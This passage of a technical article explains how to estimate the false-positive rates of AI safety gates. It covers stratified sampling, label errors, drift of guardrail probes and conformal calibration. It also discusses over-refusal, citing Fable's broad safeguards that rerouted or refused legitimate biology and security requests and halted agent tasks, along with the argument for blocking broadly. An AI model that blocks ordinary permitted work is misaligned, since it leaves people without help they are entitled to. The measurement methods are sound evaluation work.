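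A fall in interventions per session also doesn't show that fewer sessions are interrupted. If five sessions in 100 used to have ten interventions each and now have four, interventions have fallen by 60%, but 5% of sessions are still interrupted. The September announcement doesn't update the launch forecast, so the two can't be compared.

The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models, and teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

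### The case for blocking broadly

At launch, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It considered the false positives acceptable because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false positive only sends the user to a weaker model.

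Mowshowitz defends the decision on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. He argues that without the broad gates, users would have had no access to Fable and would have got Opus for all of their requests instead of 5%. On this view, a biologist who got Opus 4.8 for every question in June was no worse off than in May, and everyone else gained.

The timing gives the argument some support. Anthropic took until 7 August to rewrite the biology rules, consult experts and retrain the classifier, which fits its estimate of weeks or months. But Anthropic might have been able to start this work earlier. Sharma and colleagues had already reduced an earlier prototype's refusals, partly by adding permitted topics to its constitution.

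The defence is also about whether the false positives were justified, so it would hold equally well at a low or high rate. It is strongest for users of Anthropic's apps, where Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Developers on the API got a refusal by default, and the unofficial testers warn that one such refusal can halt a whole task when several agents work together. Fable ranked 94th on GPQA Diamond when refusals were counted as failures.

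## How to sample so that the rate can be estimated

The published figures for Fable 5 do not include its false-positive rate on all the clean requests that users send. An operator with access to the traffic can estimate such a rate from a few thousand labelled requests, provided that every request has a known chance of selection. The steps are:

1. Fix the target population, the unit of counting and the policy.
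2. List the sources of traffic and divide them into strata.
3. Draw inputs at random within each stratum.
4. Run the gate on them and label them under the policy.
5. Weight each stratum by its share of clean traffic.
6. Report the rate with its counts, its uncertainty and its gaps.

### Population, unit and policy

The tester needs a rule that determines whether any given input belongs to the target population, such as "all requests to the chat app between 1 and 30 September". Nobody can draw a random sample from "typical use", because it doesn't specify which inputs count. The tester should also sample from the whole period. If the sample is the first 5,000 requests on a Monday morning, requests about evening homework and weekend projects have no chance of being selected. Before counting, the tester has to choose whether the unit is a request, a session or a user.

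The policy has to stay fixed during the test. Otherwise, a developer can look at the flagged inputs, decide that some of them break the rules after all, and relabel false positives as correct flags. Labellers should therefore use a dated version of the policy and not know which inputs the gate flagged.

### Choosing the strata

The operator of a large product might divide its traffic into strata by app or programming interface, language, length, and whether a request contains uploaded files or the web pages or program output that an agent's tools return. The operator's logs usually record these features, so software can sort millions of requests without anyone reading them.

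Some subjects that need their own strata are easy to overlook. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) collected benign prompts from five kinds of source and ran a safety classifier on them. The classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong then removed those prompts from the benign set, and some of them may have been harmful, but a developer who thought only of chemistry and hacking would have had no stratum for fiction. The last stratum should be "everything else", so that the shares add up to 100%.

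An estimate can be valid even if the strata are badly chosen. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) stratifies a language model's outputs by the model's reported confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether they are correct. The estimate is still valid because it requires only random sampling within each stratum and correct weights, but poor strata make it less precise. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares sampling designs on six datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, stratified sampling was no better than simple random sampling. A design that also favoured inputs with signs of uncertainty in the classifier's scores was about nine times as efficient with 100 labels.

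Testers can favour suspicious inputs in this way only if they know each input's chance of selection. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that ranks the alarms of agent monitors so that reviewers see the likeliest mistakes first. With an audit budget of 5%, it finds a third more false alarms than an earlier method. A developer can use this ranking to find errors to fix, but not to estimate a rate, because lower-ranked alarms have no chance of selection.

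### The estimator and its variance

Suppose the tester draws n_k clean inputs at random from stratum k and the gate flags x_k of them. With w_k as the stratum's share of clean traffic, the estimate is

estimated FPR = Σ w_k × x_k / n_k

If f_k is the true rate in stratum k, the observed rate x_k / n_k has a variance of f_k(1 − f_k) / n_k. Multiplying a quantity by w_k multiplies its variance by w_k², and the variances of independent samples add up, so

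variance = Σ w_k² × f_k(1 − f_k) / n_k

The standard error is the square root of this sum. If many inputs come from the same users or templates, the effective sample size should replace n_k.

For a fixed total sample, the variance is smallest when n_k is proportional to w_k√(f_k(1 − f_k)), a rule called Neyman allocation. Larger strata and strata that the gate flags more often get more of the sample. Since f_k is unknown in advance, a rough value can come from a small pilot sample or an earlier version of the gate.

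Testers also don't know in advance which inputs are clean. They can draw from all the traffic in a stratum, label what they draw, and count each input in proportion to how many others it represents. If input i had a chance a_i of selection, it represents 1/a_i inputs, and

estimated FPR = (sum of 1/a_i over clean, flagged inputs) / (sum of 1/a_i over clean inputs)

This is a Horvitz–Thompson ratio. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses it to measure the error rates of a model that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports.

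### An example with three strata

Consider an invented product with the following clean traffic:

| Stratum | Share of clean inputs | FPR | Contribution to overall FPR | Expected number in a simple random sample | Number in a stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 0.02% | 0.018 points | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Uploaded documents | 9% | 0.2% | 0.018 points | 450 | 1,500 |
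| Biology questions | 1% | 10% | 0.100 points | 50 | 1,500 |

The overall FPR is 0.136%. Biology questions are 1% of the inputs but cause almost three-quarters of the false positives.

With a simple random sample of 5,000 clean inputs, the estimated rate has a standard error of √(0.00136 × 0.99864 / 5,000), or about 0.052 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 or so biology questions in the sample, since the gate could easily flag as few as two of them or as many as nine.

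The stratified sample in the last column also has 5,000 inputs, but its standard error is about 0.031 points. A simple random sample would need about 13,900 inputs to be as precise. The stratified sample also gives a useful rate for biology questions alone, with a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 4.2.

Stratification helps here because the tester oversamples the small, error-prone stratum. Drawing 4,500, 450 and 50 inputs, in proportion to the traffic, would give a standard error of 0.050 points, almost the same as simple random sampling. Neyman allocation would draw roughly 3,220, 1,020 and 760 inputs and give 0.028 points, so the rounder numbers in the table are nearly as precise.

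The weights matter as much as the sample. If biology questions were really 2% of clean traffic and everyday questions 89%, the overall FPR would be 0.236%, so a one-point error in a weight would move the estimate by 0.1 points, over three times its standard error. Software can easily count the requests in each stratum. If it counts 100,000 requests, the uncertainty in biology's 1% share barely affects the standard error, which stays at about 0.031 points.

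Small counts can also make the standard error calculated from the data too small. In two out of three such samples, the gate flags none of the 2,000 everyday questions, and the variance formula then treats that stratum's rate as known to be zero. With flags on 0 everyday questions, 3 documents and 150 biology questions, the estimate is 0.118% and the calculated standard error is 0.013 points, less than half the true value.

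A safer method is to calculate an exact upper bound for each stratum at a confidence level of 98.3%, which keeps the combined chance of error across the three bounds below 5%, and then add the weighted bounds. The resulting overall upper bound of 0.36% is cautious because it allows all three rates to be at their limits at once. A simple random sample with seven flags in 5,000 would give a smaller upper bound, 0.26%, despite its larger standard error. A tester who needs a low upper bound should therefore test more everyday questions. If the gate flagged 4 of 20,000 everyday questions, the stratified bound would fall to about 0.22%.

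### Kinds of input nobody listed

A random sample of all traffic includes unlisted kinds of input in proportion to how common they are, so they do not bias the estimate of the overall rate. They matter if a tester builds a control set from a list or claims that the rate is low for every kind of input.

One way to find kinds of requests that need their own stratum is to cluster the traffic. Software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups requests with similar numbers. Reviewers then read a few requests from each cluster and look for subjects that no stratum covers and for clusters with many flags. Clustering separates requests by topic better than by form. A short coding question and the same question with a whole code repository attached may end up in the same cluster, although a gate may treat them very differently.

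Another check is to hold out a whole source, such as uploaded files. The tester draws up the strata without looking at the files, uses the flag rates in those strata to predict the rate on files, and then measures it. If the measured rate is much higher than predicted, the strata are missing something. In Fomin's experiment, this kind of test exposed the false positives on company emails.

The Good–Turing estimate shows how much of the traffic may be in clusters that the sample missed entirely. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The formula is

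share of traffic in unseen clusters ≈ clusters seen exactly once / requests sampled

If 150 clusters appear exactly once in a sample of 5,000 requests, about 3% of traffic lies in clusters that the sample doesn't contain. A request picked at random from the sample has a 3% chance (150 in 5,000) of being the only one from its cluster, and so of having no match among the other 4,999. A new request has almost the same chance of having no match in the sample. If another 60 clusters appear exactly twice, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

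The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much unseen clusters add to the overall FPR. If the gate flags 6 of the 150 lone requests and all 6 are clean, unseen clusters add about 6 in 5,000, or 0.12 percentage points. Without knowing how many lone requests were wrongly flagged, the tester could say only that unseen clusters add at most about 3 points.

The estimate depends on how finely the software divides the traffic. It is 100% if every request forms its own cluster and 0% if there is only one cluster. It also applies only to the period of the sample, so it doesn't cover new kinds of requests that users start sending later.

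### Errors in the labels

At rates well below 1%, mistakes in the labels can outnumber the gate's mistakes. If a share e of the inputs labelled clean are really dangerous, the test will show

apparent FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR

If a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a true-positive rate of 90%, one dangerous input per thousand in a supposedly harmless sample raises the measured false-positive rate to 0.14%, almost three times the true rate.

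The *SingProbe Technical Report* calls its results "apparent FPRs" because nobody had checked every item in its five harmless datasets for safety, so some of the flags may be correct and the true rates slightly lower. The larger of its two main probes flagged 0.25% of the roughly 15,000 prompts in Dolly, or about 38 prompts, which one person could read in an hour. If 15 of them were unsafe, the FPR would be about 0.15%.

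Careful labelling does not remove the problem, because people disagree about what a policy covers. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that its reference labels agree with human labels on 92% of one safety dataset and 93% of another. Even the lower disagreement rate, 7%, is 140 times an FPR of 0.05%.

Most of those disagreements would barely affect an FPR. If labellers wrongly call an unflagged clean input dangerous, the denominator shrinks by one, whereas a wrong label on a flagged input adds or removes a false positive. Testers should therefore give every flagged input to several reviewers, whatever its first label, and mix in some unflagged inputs so that the reviewers can't infer the gate's decision.

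Testers can also correct for reviewers' known error rates. Suppose reviewers call a clean input dangerous with probability a and a dangerous input clean with probability b. If they judge a share v' of the flagged inputs to be clean, the true share is

v = (v' − b) / (1 − a − b)

With v' = 75% and both error rates at 8%, v is about 80%. At a flag rate of 0.05%, this correction would raise the estimated FPR from 0.0375% to 0.040%. Errors of 8% are therefore tolerable when they affect only the labels of flagged inputs.

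Weighting makes some labels matter much more than others. In the three-stratum example, a single flagged everyday question that reviewers wrongly call clean adds 0.9 / 2,000, or 0.045 percentage points, which is a third of the overall FPR. The same mistake on a biology question adds less than 0.001 points. *Counting the Uncounted* took extra reports from one group to avoid this problem. With only 15 reports from that group, one labelling mistake would have counted more than 300 times and made up most of the estimated false positives. The final sample had no false positives, but it contained only 27 reports without a pregnancy. Even if those 27 were a simple random sample, the upper bound on the FPR would be 10.5%.

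Labellers can also agree on a wrong label. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes online shopping data labelled by language models. Other models agreed with 88.9% of the labels, and counting all of these as correct gave an accuracy of 92.6%. Experts then checked 400 of the agreed labels. They overturned 12 of the 300 on which agreement was mixed and none of the 100 on which the models were unanimous. Including these errors lowered the accuracy to 90.5%. If a gate and its labellers share a bias against some harmless subject, they will agree on the wrong answer, so reviewers should check some of the cases where they agree.

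Developers who can't afford enough human labels often use a language model as a judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests one on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. The judge found a security risk in 65.5% of them and human experts in 52.5%. Prediction-powered inference corrects such a bias with a small set of expert labels:

estimate = judge's average on all inputs + average of (expert label − judge's label) on the expert-labelled inputs

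This works well when both answers are common, as they are here. If only one input in a thousand is a false positive, a random sample of 500 expert-labeled inputs will usually include one or none, and the correction will be very uncertain. In that case, experts should label mainly flagged inputs, and the estimate should weight the labels to account for the uneven sampling.

### When the model or the traffic changes

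An estimate for September applies to September's gate and traffic. A gate that reads a model's internal activations can change even if nobody edits it, because updating the model changes the activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced each model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold.

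The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. With the same two models, a probe on another layer flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the change and 48.0% after it. Eight of the ten comparisons in which the FPR at least doubled came from one group of nine, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The other nine comparisons mostly involved smaller changes, and the FPR at least doubled in only two of them.

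The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in the worst case, so a developer who monitored AUROC would not have noticed a problem. Raising every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but increases the FPR at a fixed threshold. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for a 1% FPR lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above it, and 15% of benign prompts score above the threshold.

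A fall in the FPR can also be a bad sign if the detection rate falls with it. After an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next, the probe's FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Developers can catch such changes without new labels by keeping a set of benign prompts and scoring them again after every update. Shire and Kim estimated the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of these scores. Their check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Their check also raised a needless alarm in about 10% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the FPR back to its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. Developers need to protect the stored set, however, because when ten of the 1,000 prompts were high-scoring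 harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Stored prompts can't reveal a change in what users send. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 scores with a reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the benign traffic was a mix of code, fiction, conversations and other prompts instead of a single dataset, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated it on the mixed traffic. These false alarms are about changes in traffic, not individual requests. Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed, perhaps because more attacks are arriving, so the operator still has to draw and label a new random sample to estimate the new FPR.

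### Setting the threshold from clean examples

So far the threshold has been fixed and the FPR unknown. In conformal calibration, the operator chooses a maximum FPR, α, and uses the scores of clean examples to find a threshold that meets it. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this method to classifiers that detect phishing and spam emails. The operator freezes the classifier and then scores n clean examples that played no part in training or tuning it. Each new input x gets the value

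p(x) = (1 + number of clean examples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The gate flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 2,000 examples and α = 1%, it flags x if at most 19 of them score at least as high as x.

The guarantee holds because a new clean input from the same population as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore 20 / 2,001, just under 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties can only lower this chance.

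The smallest possible value of p(x) is 1/(n + 1), so an operator who wants an FPR of at most 0.05% needs at least 1,999 examples, or the gate will never flag anything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn. With 100 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 100 scores, and the gate's true FPR will exceed 2% about 13% of the time. With 2,000 examples and no ties, the true FPR will usually be between 0.6% and 1.5%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples.

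Lowering the FPR may greatly reduce detection. GPT-4o, prompted to rate each email, used only ten different scores, so few thresholds were possible. With an ordinary threshold, it caught 88.7% of the bad emails at an FPR of 1.5%. Conformal calibration with a 1% target required a much stricter threshold, which caught only 56.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. The researchers judged this unusable.

Above all, the guarantee requires future clean inputs to be exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this requirement, but it generally fails when the examples and future inputs come from different sources. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on legitimate Enron emails with a 1% target and tested it on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, the FPR was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when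 the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin.

If the two populations differ by a total variation distance of ε, the guaranteed upper limit on the FPR rises from α to α + ε. This distance is the largest difference between the populations in the probability of any set of inputs. If 5% of next month's clean requests are of a kind absent from the examples, ε is at least 5%, so with a 1% target the guaranteed limit is at least 6%.

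Even examples from the right product can be a biased sample. An operator might calibrate on requests that the old gate passed, because reviewers have already accepted them as clean. If the old gate flagged 1% of clean requests, the highest-scoring clean requests are missing from the sample. A new threshold that flags the top 1% of the sample will also flag the missing requests, so the true FPR will be about 2%.

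Operators can try to correct for a mismatch between old and new inputs by weighting the examples with estimated density ratios. In Leong's tests, this failed for three of four classifiers. The model that estimated the ratios separated the old and new inputs perfectly, so it gave every example the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios helped with one type of change, but Leong did not test it on the others. Drawing a fresh random sample of clean inputs is more reliable.

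### Privacy, cost and products without users

Shadow deployment limits how many user requests staff have to read, which may matter to developers who object to staff reading them. Software can run the gate on live traffic and keep only the counts for each stratum. Someone still has to read the flagged requests to label them, but at a flag rate of 0.05% that is only 500 in a million. If a customer's contract forbids even that, the operator can count the customer's flags and use the flag rate to put an upper limit on the FPR.

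Shadow deployment leaves out the effects of blocking. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a study of gates for AI agents, shows that when a block changes what an agent does next, records of the agent running without a gate may not be enough to determine how many false blocks the live system would produce. For example, an agent blocked from sending a harmless email may try three other tools, giving the gate three more chances to make a mistake.

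Labelling can also take a long time, about 170 hours for 5,000 inputs at two minutes each. An operator with live traffic can avoid most of this work by having reviewers label only flagged inputs.

The same shortcut is less useful for measuring missed attacks, because they have to be found among the many inputs that passed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scanner for rule violations in records of AI agents. Its developers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark but struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, so their estimates of the detection rate remained imprecise.

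A new product has no traffic to sample, so the developer can start with public chat collections such as WildChat, which cost little to test. These contain few of the uploaded files, tool outputs and business requests that the new product may receive. They also contain some harmful requests, and the developer may already have used them to tune the gate. Traffic from an older product is closer to what the new one will receive, but it lacks the uses that only the new model makes possible.

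Staged release gives better evidence. The developer opens the product to a random 1% of users, measures the FPR, and then admits more. The selection must be random because invited companies and volunteers differ from other users. Estimates for small strata are still imprecise. If the first 10,000 requests are all clean and include 100 biology questions, and the gate flags none of those 100, its FPR on such questions could still be as high as 3%. The early sample also leaves out later users and new uses, so the developer should repeat the measurement as the release grows.

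### What to report

Published evaluations often omit the false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against planted documents, which attackers add to a collection that an AI model searches, and found that 12 left this rate out. A target rate is a poor substitute for a measured one. Kumar and Sahaym tested two filters whose thresholds were meant to remove 1% of clean documents, and one removed 0.3% while the other removed 10.3%.

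Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined six defences for this protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. Only three had a usable false-positive rate, and these rates were not comparable because one depended on the threshold, another on the underlying model and the third on which protections were switched on. Both surveys are small and neither covers gates against misuse, but a missing or ambiguous rate causes the same difficulty for such gates.

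Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also audited their own system, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its FPR was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only blocks did. The FPR also depended on how the test set was built. About two-thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed templates, and putting harmless texts into templates lowered the FPR from 21.2% to 3.2%.

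To let readers interpret a false-positive rate, a report should state:

- the versions of the model, gate and policy, the threshold, and the dates of the test
- which actions count as a flag, including fallbacks and referrals to a reviewer
- the target population and the unit of counting
- where the inputs came from, how the testers chose or wrote them, and whether anyone had used them to tune the gate
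- for each stratum, its share of clean traffic, the number of clean inputs tested and the number flagged
- who labelled the inputs, whether they knew the gate's decision, and how often they disagreed
- the overall rate, its interval, the formula for the interval and any adjustment for related inputs
- which parts of the traffic had no chance of selection, and how large they are

For the invented product with three strata, the main part of such a report could be a few lines long: "In September, the gate blocked or rerouted 0 of 2,000 clean everyday questions, 3 of 1,500 clean documents and 150 of 1,500 clean biology questions. Weighting these results by each group's share of clean requests (90%, 9% and 1%) gives a false-positive rate of 0.12%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.36%. The sample excludes business customers, who sent 8% of all requests."
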